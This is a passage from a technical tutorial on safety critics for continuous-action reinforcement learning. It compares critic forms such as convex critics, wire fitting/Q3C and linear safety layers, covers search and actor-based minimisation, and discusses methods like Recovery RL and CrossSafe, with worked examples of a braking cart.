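The barrier is a problem for a safety critic because the best action is often at a limit. If the score falls linearly by 1 across the range, the method with a full-strength barrier stops 73 per cent of the way to the best action. For the cart, that means braking at 46 per cent instead of fully. A smaller barrier weight reduces the error.

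Convexity can also make a critic unsafe. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle and can pass it on either side. Swerving left and swerving right both score −0.5, and driving straight should score well above zero. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so a convex critic that scores both swerves correctly must score driving straight at −0.5 or less. A safety filter would then let the car hit the obstacle.

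In practice, training would approximate the two-unit critic with the convex function that has the smallest average squared error, which is the straight line −0.1 − 0.2a. Its minimum is at the correct action, but its score there is −0.3 instead of −0.7. At a = 0 it gives −0.1 instead of 0.3, so it classifies an unsafe action as safe. A quadratic bowl is also convex, so it cannot do better. Both forms are therefore best for systems with one good response in each state, such as a vehicle that can only brake.

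### Interpolating between control points

Baird and Klopf (1993), in *Reinforcement Learning with High-Dimensional, Continuous Actions*, proposed a form that can have many separate dips. For each state, a network outputs a set of control points, each consisting of an action aᵢ and a score qᵢ. The critic's score for any other action is a weighted average of the qᵢ. In minimising form,

Q(s,a) = (sum of wᵢ qᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ), with wᵢ = 1 / ( |a − aᵢ|² + c (qᵢ − q_min) )

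where q_min is the lowest of the qᵢ and c is a smoothing constant of zero or more. As the state changes, each control point traces out a curve, or wire, and Baird and Klopf accordingly called the method wire fitting.

Take three control points from the two-unit critic: a score of −0.3 at a = −1, 0.3 at a = 0 and −0.7 at a = 1. Let c = 0.1, so the second term in the denominators is 0.04, 0.1 and 0. At a = 0.5, the weights are

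- 1 / (2.25 + 0.04) = 0.44 for the point at −1
- 1 / (0.25 + 0.1) = 2.86 for the point at 0
- 1 / (0.25 + 0) = 4 for the point at 1

The weighted average is (−0.13 + 0.86 − 2.8) / 7.29 = −0.28. The same calculation for other actions gives the following scores.

| Action | Wire-fitting score | Two-unit critic |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| −0.5 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
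| 1 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

The lowest score is at a control point for any choice of points. All the weights are positive, so the average cannot be lower than q_min. As the action approaches the control point with score q_min, both terms in that point's denominator go to zero, so its weight grows without limit and the average approaches q_min. A program can therefore find the minimum by comparing the qᵢ, without using the interpolation formula.

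Unlike a convex critic, this one keeps the hump between the two dips. It can't produce a score outside the range of the qᵢ, and with few control points it loses detail between them. At a = −0.5, for example, it gives a small margin that does not exist. Baird and Klopf claim that, with enough parameters, it can represent any continuous function to any accuracy. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof, but the proof uses weights based on the distance |a − aᵢ|, while the paper's method uses the squared distance.

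Comparing the qᵢ finds the exact minimum of the trained critic, but this may not be the safest action. If no control point has moved to the safest action, the critic has no minimum there and the comparison will miss it. The network that places the control points outputs candidate actions, much as an actor does, but it learns by fitting Bellman targets instead of following the critic's gradient.

### Q3C and its results

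Early attempts to use wire fitting with deep networks performed poorly. Korkmaz and colleagues revived it in Q3C, which adds target networks and exploration noise from the actor-critic method TD3 and makes four other changes. First, one network proposes the control points and a second network scores them, so that nearly identical actions get nearly identical scores. Second, the average includes only the control points with the largest weights, typically 10 out of 20. Third, an extra training loss pushes the control points apart, because they otherwise cluster at the edges of the action range. Finally, Q3C rescales the score differences in the weights so that the distances still matter when rewards are large.

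The comparison uses tasks with reward, where higher returns are better. In the restricted versions of three tasks, only actions inside certain spheres have any effect. Nearby actions can therefore have very different values, and the critic's value estimates have many suboptimal local maxima. The table gives the mean final return and standard deviation over ten random seeds.

| Task | TD3 | NAF | Original wire fitting | Q3C |
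|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −145 ± 25 | −252 ± 57 | −352 ± 390 | −160 ± 16 |
| Swimmer | 301 ± 126 | 21 ± 13 | 314 ± 106 | 316 ± 15 |
| Hopper | 3,113 ± 888 | 501 ± 241 | 1,988 ± 1,127 | 3,206 ± 407 |
| BipedalWalker | 310 ± 11 | −108 ± 35 | 70 ± 100 | 290 ± 26 |
| Walker2D | 4,771 ± 560 | 2,180 ± 1,035 | 2,462 ± 1,095 | 3,977 ± 880 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 ± 1,077 | 3,532 ± 803 | 7,546 ± 1,234 | 9,469 ± 949 |
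| Ant | 5,168 ± 673 | −18 ± 0.3 | 1,155 ± 421 | 3,698 ± 1,315 |
| Restricted InvertedPendulum | 783 ± 349 | 910 ± 120 | 386 ± 308 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Restricted HalfCheetah | 2,277 ± 2,037 | 4,867 ± 1,488 | −2,140 ± 4,702 | 4,358 ± 1,503 |
| Restricted Hopper | 1,407 ± 1,163 | 462 ± 389 | 170 ± 812 | 1,974 ± 1,170 |

Q3C came close to TD3 on most of the seven standard tasks but fell well short on Ant, which has eight action dimensions, the most in the table. NAF did much worse than both on all seven. Gu and colleagues had found NAF faster and more effective than the actor-critic methods of 2016, so either those methods have since improved a great deal or NAF depends heavily on the task and settings.

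Q3C beat TD3 on all three restricted tasks, though only by about half a standard deviation on Hopper. NAF had the highest mean on restricted HalfCheetah. Korkmaz and colleagues suggest that a quadratic critic may be good enough there, which is surprising because they had made the task harder by shrinking the spheres. A simple critic can apparently do well even when the true scores are irregular.

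Actors don't always fail on irregular surfaces. In separate timing runs with five seeds, TD3 never reached the target return on any restricted task, but SAC, which explores differently, reached it on all three. Q3C was faster than SAC, taking 12 minutes against 17 on InvertedPendulum, 4 hours against 6.6 on HalfCheetah and 0.7 hours against 1.3 on Hopper. Q3C was also faster than SAC on the three standard tasks, but TD3 was clearly faster than both on two of them. On standard Hopper, for example, TD3 took 33 minutes and Q3C took 58. The interpolation takes about as much time as removing the actor saves.

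The largest action space in these tests had 26 dimensions, for a simulated hand using a hammer. In this preliminary experiment, Q3C matched TD3's success rate with only 70 control points. So the number of points need not grow exponentially with the number of action dimensions, as it would with a grid. But none of the experiments trained a critic on peak harm.

### Actions that enter linearly

For some systems, physics gives the critic a simple form. A system is control-affine if its state changes at a rate f(s) + G(s)a, where f and G can depend on the state in any way but the action enters linearly. Most machines driven by forces or torques fit this description. Over a short time step, as long as the worst harm still lies ahead, the safety critic is then approximately linear:

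Q(s,a) ≈ b(s) + c(s)·a

If each action has its own range, the controller finds the minimum by setting each action to its lower limit when its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit when it is negative. For the humanoid, this would take 29 comparisons.

The score's curvature depends on the length of the time step. For the cart at 3 metres per second with one decision per second, the score contains the terms 3.5a and 0.5a². At 50 decisions per second, these become 0.0602a and 0.0002a², so the curvature is negligible.

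Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use a linear model to correct unsafe actions. Their network predicts how the harm at the next step depends on the action:

h(s′) ≈ h(s) + g(s)·a

Given a proposed action a₀, their safety layer looks for the closest action whose predicted harm is at most a chosen limit C. With one constraint, this quadratic program has an exact solution:

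a = a₀ − λ g(s), where λ = max{ 0, (h(s) + g(s)·a₀ − C) / (g(s)·g(s)) }

Suppose h(s) = −0.2, C = −0.1, g(s) = (0.3, 0.4) and a₀ = (1, 1). The predicted harm is 0.5, which is 0.6 over the limit. Dividing by g·g = 0.25 gives λ = 2.4, so the corrected action is (0.28, 0.04), with a predicted harm of −0.1. The formula also works with several constraints if at most one affects the solution, for example when only the nearest obstacle matters. It does not enforce limits on the actions.

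Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two tasks with a ball that must stay inside a region and two with a spaceship that must not touch the walls. They trained a network with ten hidden units on 1,000 episodes of random actions, then added the layer to DDPG, another actor-critic method. With the layer, DDPG never violated a constraint in ten runs on each task, while DDPG alone and DDPG with penalties near the walls both had many violations. When they instead held one random action for a whole episode, the network predicted harm more accurately on the resulting data, but the layer performed worse.

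The layer checks only the next step, though. With C = 0 and one decision per second, it would let the cart coast from five metres away at 3 metres per second, because the cart would still be two metres from the wall at the next step. By then the cart could no longer stop in time. Dalal and colleagues handled inertia by starting corrections some distance before the wall, a twentieth of the corridor's width in one spaceship task. The margin must be large enough for the highest speed, which makes the system more cautious than necessary at lower speeds.

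Using the safety value removes the need for such a margin. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, train one network for V(s) and another for the rate at which V changes under each action. With signs flipped, the rate is

r(s,a) = c(s)·a − (min over a′ of c(s)·a′) + b(s)

The first two terms cancel at the best action, so the lowest possible rate is b(s). This makes the minimum in the training target available immediately. The filter then chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

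r(s,a) ≤ −α V(s)

V is negative in a safe state, so harm may rise, but more slowly as V approaches zero. The constant α sets how quickly the system may use up its safety margin.

For the cart, V = p + v²/2, so r = v(1 + a). At 5 metres from the wall and 3 metres per second, V is −0.5. With α = 0.5, the rule requires 3(1 + a) ≤ 0.25. If the ordinary controller proposes coasting, the filter therefore brakes at 92 per cent. With α = 5, it brakes at only 17 per cent at first but will have to brake harder later.

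If no action satisfies the rule, the filter falls back on the action that lowers harm fastest. After training, Kim and Kim ran a million filtering calls on each of four simulated systems. The three simplest never needed the fallback. Hopper, a one-legged robot whose foot hits the ground and so breaks the theory's smoothness assumptions, needed it in 0.23 per cent of calls. That figure counts calls where the filter found no solution, not falls. In learning experiments on Hopper and a double pendulum, the filter led to far fewer failures than the baselines, including a version that intervened only near the boundary and then took the extreme action. Kim and Kim conclude that such abrupt switching is unsuitable for unstable systems. They and Dalal and colleagues tested systems with at most three action dimensions, so there is little evidence for high-dimensional robots.

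Limits on how fast the actions can change lead to another shortcut. Kim, Shin and Yang (2021), in *Hamilton–Jacobi Deep Q-Learning for Deterministic Continuous-Time Systems with Lipschitz Continuous Controls*, assume that the action can move at a speed of at most L. For a critic that the controller minimises, their rule gives the next action after a time step τ as

a_next = a − τL ∇Q / |∇Q|

where ∇Q is the slope of the critic with respect to the action. With L = 5 per second and 50 decisions per second, each step has length 0.1. Following the slope is normally only a local search, but here the critic's score for an action already includes the time needed to move from it to a better one. If the critic is accurate, its slope therefore points in the best direction. Kim and colleagues derived the rule for rewards that add up over time, so using it for peak harm would require a separate derivation.

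### Searching an unrestricted critic

Search methods only need to score actions with the critic, though some also need its gradient with respect to the action. Every score they return belongs to a permitted action, so missing the critic's minimum can only make a state look less safe than it would at the true minimum.

Uniform sampling is the simplest search:

1. Draw N actions at random from the permitted range.
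2. Score them all with the critic in one batch.
3. Return the action with the lowest score.

Each draw has a 1 per cent chance of landing in the best 1 per cent of the range by volume, so the chance that all N draws miss it is 0.99ᴺ. This drops below 1 per cent at N = 459. The required number of draws is the same for one action dimension or 29, so sampling appears to avoid the growth in points that makes a grid impractical.

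However, an action in the best 1 per cent may be much worse than the minimum. An interval containing 1 per cent of the range is narrow in one dimension, but in 29 dimensions a cube containing 1 per cent of the volume spans 85 per cent of the range in every dimension, since 0.85²⁹ is about 0.01.

Suppose a critic's score is the average of 29 actions, each between −1 and 1. The minimum is −1, when every action is −1. But high and low values in a random draw mostly cancel out, so the best 1 per cent of draws score below about −0.25. The best of 459 draws scores about −0.32 on average, and even the best of a million scores only about −0.5. If the critic added 0.6 to every score, the minimum would be −0.4, but the best of 459 draws would typically score 0.28, and the search would label a feasible state infeasible. Because this critic is linear, checking the signs of its 29 coefficients would give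 the exact minimum.

Cross-entropy search uses each batch of samples to choose the next:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each action, wide enough to cover its range.
2. Draw a batch of actions and clip them to the permitted range.
3. Score the batch and keep the best tenth or so.
4. Set the mean and standard deviation of each distribution to those of the actions kept.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few rounds and return the best action found.

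Suppose the first batch on the averaging critic is 459 uniform draws. The best tenth score about −0.19 on average, so the second batch starts from there. Its best action scores about −0.47, close to the result of a million uniform draws.

The method works less well when the critic has several local minima. If the best tenth of the samples comes from two of them, the new mean lies in between, and later rounds usually settle on the minimum that supplied more samples. The method can therefore choose a wide, shallow minimum over a deep, narrow one. Korkmaz and colleagues list early convergence to such local optima as a weakness, along with heavy computation and sampling that becomes less efficient as the number of actions grows.

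Gradient descent with restarts uses the slope of the critic:

1. Draw M starting actions at random.
2. For each one, compute the slope of the critic with respect to the action.
3. Take a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and clip the result to the permitted range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Score the M final actions and return the lowest.

On the averaging critic, a single start reaches −1 because the slope leads there from every point. On the two-unit critic, half of the range leads to the true minimum and half to the false one, so the chance that ten starts all miss the true minimum is about one in a thousand. If only 1 per cent of the range led to the true minimum, it would take 459 starts to have a 99 per cent chance of finding it. The number of actions matters less here than the number of false minima and how much of the range leads to each.

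Dalal and colleagues tried gradient descent on an unrestricted network before settling on their linear model. Gradient descent corrected unsafe actions, but they found it inferior. Running it for every decision took a lot of computation. The slope was much steeper for some actions than for others, which made the search unstable and slow unless they chose the step size carefully. The search could also end in a local minimum, and they had to tune a penalty weight for each constraint.

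Searching for each action is often fast enough for a running robot, since gradient ascent and cross-entropy search both took less than a millisecond on the small critics in *CAQL*. During training, one critic update with 459 samples for each of 256 transitions requires about 117,500 evaluations just to compute the targets, compared with 256 if an actor chooses the actions.

### Masking unsafe samples

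A safety filter can often do without the minimum, because any action that scores below the threshold will do. The method of Srinivasan and colleagues takes advantage of this. Their critic predicts the probability of failure, and a separate policy, trained for the task, proposes the candidates:

1. Draw k actions from the task policy.
2. Score each one with the safety critic.
3. Discard every action whose predicted risk is above the threshold.
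4. Choose at random among the rest, favouring those that the task policy considers more likely.
5. If no action is left, take the one with the lowest predicted risk.

The task policy concentrates the samples on useful actions, so the method can cope with more dimensions than uniform sampling. If 5 per cent of the policy's proposals are safe, 100 draws have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one safe action. But in an emergency, the policy may propose 100 similar actions that are all unsafe. The fallback then returns the best of them, even if a very different action would be safe. Some methods train several actors to propose more varied candidates.

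The critic and policy first trained on an easier task, where failures were acceptable. At that stage the system chose actions with risks just below the threshold, to teach the critic where the boundary lies. It then learned a harder task with the mask in place. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, the system failed in 1 per cent of episodes. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5 per cent of the time, a third as often as with SAC alone. A simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom dropped its cube less often than with any other method tested, although SAC was better at turning the cube. The threshold also controlled how much risk the system took. In the navigation task, the system crossed the bridge at a threshold of 0.2 but took the long way round at 0.05.

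Srinivasan and colleagues prove that masking keeps the discounted risk of failure below the threshold, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right for all the actions it has seen, and its training data must cover everything the system meets later. Any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above the threshold. Every non-failure state must also have an action that leads to another non-failure state. A cart 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second meets this last condition, since a second of full braking leaves it half a metre from the wall, but it can no longer avoid hitting it. Avoiding failure at each next step therefore does not guarantee long-term safety, so the proof depends on the critic to detect such states early.

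### Choosing between the methods

If the action enters linearly and the controller acts often, the linear form is hard to improve on because it gives the exact minimum with almost no computation. A quadratic or convex critic is reasonable when each state has one good response, but a poor choice if safe actions lie on both sides of an unsafe one. Control points can handle that case and still give an exact minimum, so they are the most promising restricted form for training a safety critic. For an existing unrestricted critic, uniform sampling is enough with two or three actions. With more, gradient descent from several starting points, ideally including the task policy's action, usually makes better use of the same computing time.

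| Method | Guarantee for the critic's minimum | Cost per decision | Number of actions | Restriction on the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic critic (NAF) | Exact if the bottom of the bowl is within the action limits | One network pass | Up to 8 in the comparison with Q3C, with poor returns | One symmetric bowl |
| Convex critic | Approximate, with a measurable gap | About five rounds of scores and slopes | No fixed limit | One bowl of any convex shape |
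| Control points (Q3C) | Exact | Scores for 3 to 70 control points | Up to 26 in a preliminary test | Detail limited by the number of points |
| Linear critic | Exact | One pass and one sign check per action, or a small quadratic program to correct a proposal | No fixed limit, but tests cover at most 3 | Linear in the action, so short time steps |
| Slope step for rate-limited actions | Best direction if the critic is accurate and the time step short | One score and one slope | No fixed limit | Defined for actions that change at a limited speed |
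| Uniform sampling | 99% chance of an action in the best 1% | 459 scores | Two or three | None |
| Cross-entropy search | None | Several batches of scores | More than uniform sampling, with falling efficiency | None |
| Gradient descent with restarts | None beyond a local minimum | Starts × steps, each with a slope | Many, if false minima are few | Must have usable slopes |
| Masked policy samples | None, but finds an action below the threshold if the sample contains one | k scores | A hand with 24 degrees of freedom | None, but needs a task policy |

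## Training an actor to approximate the minimum

The search methods above start from scratch in every state. If the cart is 5 metres from the wall and later 4.99 metres from it at the same speed, a search has to find full braking twice. An actor avoids this repetition because training adjusts one set of weights over many states, and a single pass through the network then gives an action for any state, including new ones. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes the actor as a network that predicts the critic's best action and improves by following the critic's slope.

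### The actor loss and its gradient

Let θ stand for the weights of the actor μ. For a batch of N states from the replay buffer, the actor loss is the critic's average score for the actor's own actions:

J(θ) = (1/N) × sum over i of Q(sᵢ, μ(sᵢ))

The actor's loss uses only the stored states, not the actions the system took in them, because the actor proposes new actions and the critic scores those.

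A weight affects the score only through the action, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∇θ J = (1/N) × sum over i of ∇θ μ(sᵢ) · ∇ₐ Q(sᵢ, a), evaluated at a = μ(sᵢ)

The factor ∇ₐ Q is the slope of the critic with respect to the action, which shows how to change the action to reduce harm. The factor ∇θ μ shows how the action changes with each of the actor's weights. Software computes both in one backward pass, from the score through the critic to the action and then through the actor to its weights. The critic's weights must stay fixed during this step, or the update could lower the loss by making the critic less accurate.

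This formula is the deterministic policy gradient. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, combined it with deep networks in an algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). They cite a 2014 proof by Silver and colleagues that it is the gradient of the policy's performance. That proof concerns sums of rewards, so peak harm needs a different justification. If the critic correctly scores the peak harm that follows when the old actor takes over after the next action, and a new actor chooses an action with an equal or lower score in every state, then the new actor's peak harm is no higher from any state, because a maximum cannot rise when none of its terms rises. But minimising the actor loss lowers only the average score, so an update can make some states worse.

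For a worked example, take the critic Q(s,a) = (a − 0.5s)², whose best action is 0.5s, and an actor with one weight, μ(s) = tanh(ws). The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Let s = 1 and w = 0:

1. The actor outputs tanh(0) = 0, and the critic scores this action at 0.25.
2. The critic's slope with respect to the action is 2(0 − 0.5) = −1, so a larger action would lower the score.
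3. The actor's slope with respect to w is s(1 − tanh²(ws)) = 1.
4. The gradient is −1 × 1 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0 to 0.1.
5. The actor now outputs about 0.0997, and the score falls to about 0.160.

A second update moves w to about 0.179 and lowers the score to about 0.104. If the updates continue, w approaches 0.549, where the actor outputs the best action, 0.5.

In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) checked a critic's slope on a system with a known solution, a particle with bounded acceleration that must stay between two limits. They trained the critic on peak harm, using the known best action in the targets. In the feasible states, the slope consistently pointed towards the correct extreme of the acceleration range, so an actor could have learned the right action from it.

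### The training loop

Before training, the program creates the critic and actor with random weights, makes a target copy of each, and usually fills the replay buffer with some initial data. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the system for one or more steps, with some random variation in the actions, and store each transition (s, a, h(s), s′) in the replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch of transitions at random from the buffer.
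3. For each transition, let the target actor μ̄ choose the next action, and compute the Bellman target y from that action.
4. Take a gradient step on the critic that reduces the average of (Q(s,a) − y)².
5. Hold the critic fixed and update the actor: θ ← θ − η∇θ J, where η is the step size.
6. Move each target weight a small fraction τ of the way towards the corresponding trained weight.

Step 3 uses the actor in place of the minimum, and step 5 improves the actor's approximation of it. Some versions use the current actor in step 3 and keep a target copy of only the critic.

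The safety actor may control the system for only a small part of data collection. In SAGE, a racing system by Chen and colleagues, one actor-critic pair learns to drive fast and another learns to stay safe. The safety actor takes over only when its critic rejects the driving actor's action, so the researchers expected most of the data to come from the driving actor. Training can use this data because the safety critic learns from whatever action the system took, and its target is computed as if the safety actor chose every action from the next step onward.

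Lillicrap and colleagues tested the reward version of the loop on more than 20 simulated tasks with the same settings. They scaled the results so that random actions scored 0 and a planner with full access to the simulator scored 1. DDPG averaged 0.90 on a running cheetah with six actions and 0.42 on a four-legged robot with 12. On a task where a seven-joint arm hits a puck, the average over five runs was 0.30, but the best score was 1.74. The method works with more actions than a grid can handle, but one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. DDPG is still used, for example in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which applies it to a simulated underwater robot that follows pipelines.

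### Deterministic and random actors

DDPG's actor gives one action per state, so the designer has to add random noise to explore other actions. The main alternative is soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor outputs a probability distribution π(a|s). The network gives a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the action. The program draws a number from that normal distribution and passes it through tanh to keep the action within its limits.

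SAC rewards the actor for high entropy, a measure of how widely the distribution spreads. With harm in place of reward, its actor minimises the average of

Q(s,a) + α log π(a|s)

over actions drawn from the distribution. The temperature α sets the weight of the entropy term. As *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) notes, the ordinary objective returns as α approaches zero. To make the chain rule work, the program writes each sample as a = tanh(m(s) + σ(s)ξ), where ξ is a random number that does not depend on the weights. The gradient can then pass through the sampled action to the mean m and the standard deviation σ.

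| | DDPG-type actor | SAC-type actor |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One action | A mean and a spread for each action |
| Exploration | Noise that the designer adds | Random draws from the actor |
| Actor loss | Q(s, μ(s)) | Q(s,a) + α log π(a given s) |
| Networks in the usual version | Actor, critic and a target copy of each | Actor, two critics and a target copy of each critic |
| Action in operation | The output | A sample, or the tanh of the mean |

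*SACn* (2025) explains that the second critic reduces a bias towards overly favourable scores. The random actor tries a range of actions during training, which can keep it from settling too early on a poor one. This may be why SAC reached the target returns on the restricted tasks in the Q3C experiments while TD3, which is deterministic, did not. *Soft Actor-Critic* mentions that a random policy can capture several good ways to act, but the usual actor has only one normal distribution before the tanh. If swerving left and swerving right are equally safe, this actor has to favour one side or spread its actions across both sides and the obstacle between them.

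### What entropy costs

A stochastic actor, by design, sometimes chooses actions that score worse than the minimum. If it could represent any distribution, its loss in a given state would be minimised by the Boltzmann distribution, where π(a|s) is proportional to exp(−Q(s,a)/α). *Weighted Entropy Modification for Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) describes SAC's actor update as fitting the policy to this distribution.

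For the quadratic critic of the previous section, with d actions and no action limits, the average excess harm has a simple formula. The Boltzmann distribution is then a normal distribution with mean m and covariance αP⁻¹, so the average excess is

E[½ (a − m)ᵀ P (a − m)] = ½ trace(P · αP⁻¹) = αd/2

The matrix P cancels out because a steeper bowl makes a given deviation raise the safety function more, but also narrows the actor's distribution by exactly enough to compensate. The result is the same if the actor can only choose a separate spread for each action dimension, as most SAC actors do.

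For a humanoid with 29 actions, the average excess is 0.29 at α = 0.02 and 2.9 at α = 0.2. If the harm function is in metres, the excess averages 29 centimetres even at the lower temperature. Its standard deviation is only about 8 centimetres, so even a lucky sample is usually well above the minimum. Executing the mean action would eliminate the excess on this critic.

The average excess is larger when the best action is at a limit. If the score rises steeply and linearly from the limit, the excess is about α per action, twice that in the quadratic case. For the cart 5 metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second with one decision per second, α = 0.2 reduces the average margin from 0.5 to about 0.3 metres, and about 8 per cent of the sampled actions brake too weakly to avoid the wall.

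Faster control makes the actor's choices less concentrated on the best action, because each action has less effect on the score. At 50 decisions per second, the cart's score changes by about 0.06 per unit of acceleration. Average braking under the Boltzmann distribution is then 67 per cent of full braking for α = 0.02 and 10 per cent for α = 0.2. Compared with full braking, one such decision worsens the score by only about 2 or 5 centimetres respectively, but the actor makes 50 of them a second.

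A temperature therefore means little without the scale of the harm function and the control rate. Multiplying the harm by 100 has the same effect on the actor as dividing α by 100. Chen and colleagues used α = 0.2 on both of their larger benchmarks, but in one they multiplied the cost by 100 because the distances were small. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes how to adjust α automatically until the actor reaches a chosen entropy. This is convenient for exploration, but it fixes the spread of actions and lets the resulting extra harm vary, when a safety actor should fix the extra harm instead.

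Ordinary SAC also includes entropy in the critic's targets. For a critic that predicts harm, this would subtract a bonus for randomness from its prediction, so a state could look safer just because the actor's actions there were more random. For an actor that spread its actions evenly over 29 dimensions, each from −1 to 1, the bonus would be about 0.4 at α = 0.02. SAGE leaves entropy out of its targets. It still computes them from sampled actions, which makes states look less safe than they are, because no sampled action can have lower predicted harm than the minimum.

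### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate actor solely to reduce harm. Most earlier methods trained one policy both to perform the task and to respect the constraints. The paper argues that these goals often conflict, so it splits them between a task policy and a recovery policy.

Thananjeyan and colleagues use a safety critic that predicts the discounted probability of a violation. At each step, the robot executes the task policy's proposed action if its predicted risk is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts. The task policy uses SAC, but the recovery policy is a deterministic actor that follows the critic's gradient as in DDPG, without an entropy term. They chose this form because they did not want the recovery policy to explore widely.

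Unlike the critic in the training loop above, this critic is trained on targets that use actions from the combined system. It therefore predicts the risk if the task policy continues whenever the filter allows it, not the lowest risk that any behaviour could achieve. When the recovery policy steps in, the program stores the outcome under the action that the task policy had proposed. Without this relabelling, the task policy would never learn what its unsafe proposals lead to, and the system rarely completed a task when it was left out.

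The researchers compared Recovery RL with five other methods on six simulated tasks, including mazes and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was about 3 times that of the next best method, over three runs per method. All the methods with a safety critic started from the same pretraining data, so better data cannot explain Recovery RL's advantage over them.

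Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the actor with a search. It learned a model of the robot's motion and used it to find a sequence of actions with low predicted risk. Both versions did well in the mazes, but the search was much better at lifting the block. The researchers suggest that the search compensates better for errors in the critic. However, the search also looks several steps ahead, so the comparison doesn't show how far the actor was from the critic's minimum.

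In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but the system did not avoid it. The actor may have chosen a poor action, the critic may have ranked the actions wrongly, or the critic may have detected the danger too late for any action to help. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

### CrossSafe

In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) use a random actor and make it less random during training. They train a single critic and a single actor on peak harm across several two-armed robots, then test them on a robot left out of training. Harm depends on the distance between an obstacle and the nearest part of the robot or the object it holds.

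| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions | 12 or 14 joint movements, depending on the robot |
| Control rate | 25 decisions per second |
| Actor | One linear layer with 514 parameters, applied to the features of each joint |
| Action limits | tanh output, scaled to each joint's speed limit |
| Temperature α | Lowered from 0.2 to 0.02 over the first 20,000 gradient steps |
| Entropy term | In the actor loss |
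| Discount factor γ | 0.9 |
| Batch size and learning rate | 64 and 0.0003 |
| Target update fraction τ | 0.005 |
| Training cycle | 1,024 gradient steps, then three new episodes |
| Action at evaluation | tanh of the mean, without sampling |

For 12 actions, the quadratic formula gives an excess of 1.2 at the start and 0.12 at the end. If distances are in metres, the final excess is about the size of the obstacle, a box roughly 11 by 15 by 12 centimetres. The formula assumes unlimited actions, so it probably overstates the excess for joints that can move only slightly in 0.04 seconds. But small movements have small effects on the score, so even a temperature of 0.02 could make the actor's choices too random, as it does with the cart. The paper's ablations did not vary α, so its effect here is unknown.

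The actor is so small because it relies on features from a much larger network, which its own updates don't change. The critic's loss trains the part of that network that CrossSafe adds. The actor therefore takes little compute, but it can use only what the critic's training has put into the features. Its one linear layer also has to turn those features into the right movement for every joint of every robot.

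The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 64.1 to 39.8 per cent on the robots used in training, and to 49.8 per cent on robots left out. Task success fell from 32.2 to 23.7 per cent on the training robots and to 29.4 per cent on the others. Among the training robots, collisions fell most on Aloha-AgileX, from 66.4 to 13.3 per cent, but average task success there fell from 24 to about 2 per cent. Speed is another obstacle to using the system on a real robot. A full pass through all the networks took 73 milliseconds, while making 25 decisions per second allows only 40 milliseconds for each. The modules that CrossSafe adds took only 13 of the 73 milliseconds.

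A filter can choose among several candidate actions. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, draw several actions from a stochastic safety actor and add random variations of the task controller's proposal. The filter picks the candidate closest to the proposal among those that pass the critic's check. This worked better overall than executing the actor's first sample.

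### Actions at their limits

The safest action is often an extreme one. The cart, for example, should brake fully, and any critic that is linear in the actions has its minimum at their limits. A tanh actor can approach a limit but never reach it. This gap is usually harmless. An input of −3 to the tanh gives 99.5 per cent braking, which makes a difference of about a centimetre in the one-second cart example.

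Moving away from the wrong limit is the greater difficulty. When the input to tanh is 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so only 1 per cent of the critic's slope reaches the actor's weights. Suppose early errors in the critic have driven the input to 3, and the corrected critic has a slope of 1 in the other direction. Gradient descent applied directly to the input, with a step size of 0.1, needs about 520 updates to return the input to zero. It needs only 14 from an input of 1, but about 27,600 from an input of 5. The Adam optimiser, which most of these systems use, enlarges the steps for weights whose gradients are consistently small. This helps less when the actor is stuck at the wrong limit in only a few states, because the other states keep the average gradient large.

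Adding noise before the tanh can also limit exploration. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* describes a controller that does this with a standard deviation of 0.10. When the input to the tanh is 3, noise of that size changes the action by only about 0.001. Lillicrap and colleagues instead added noise to the action itself.

Several measures keep the tanh inputs moderate. Lillicrap and colleagues initialised the actor's last-layer weights between −0.003 and 0.003, so that the first actions were near zero, where the slope of tanh is close to 1. They also normalised the inputs to the layers, because states mix quantities with very different units and ranges. The actor loss can also include a small penalty on the square of the tanh input.

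SAC's entropy term has a similar effect, since a distribution concentrated at a limit has low entropy. But the term also keeps the actor from using the full range. In the one-second cart example with α = 0.2, the best SAC actor brakes at about 95 per cent even when it executes its mean action, which leaves a margin of 0.38 metres instead of 0.5. With α = 0.02, it brakes at about 99.5 per cent.

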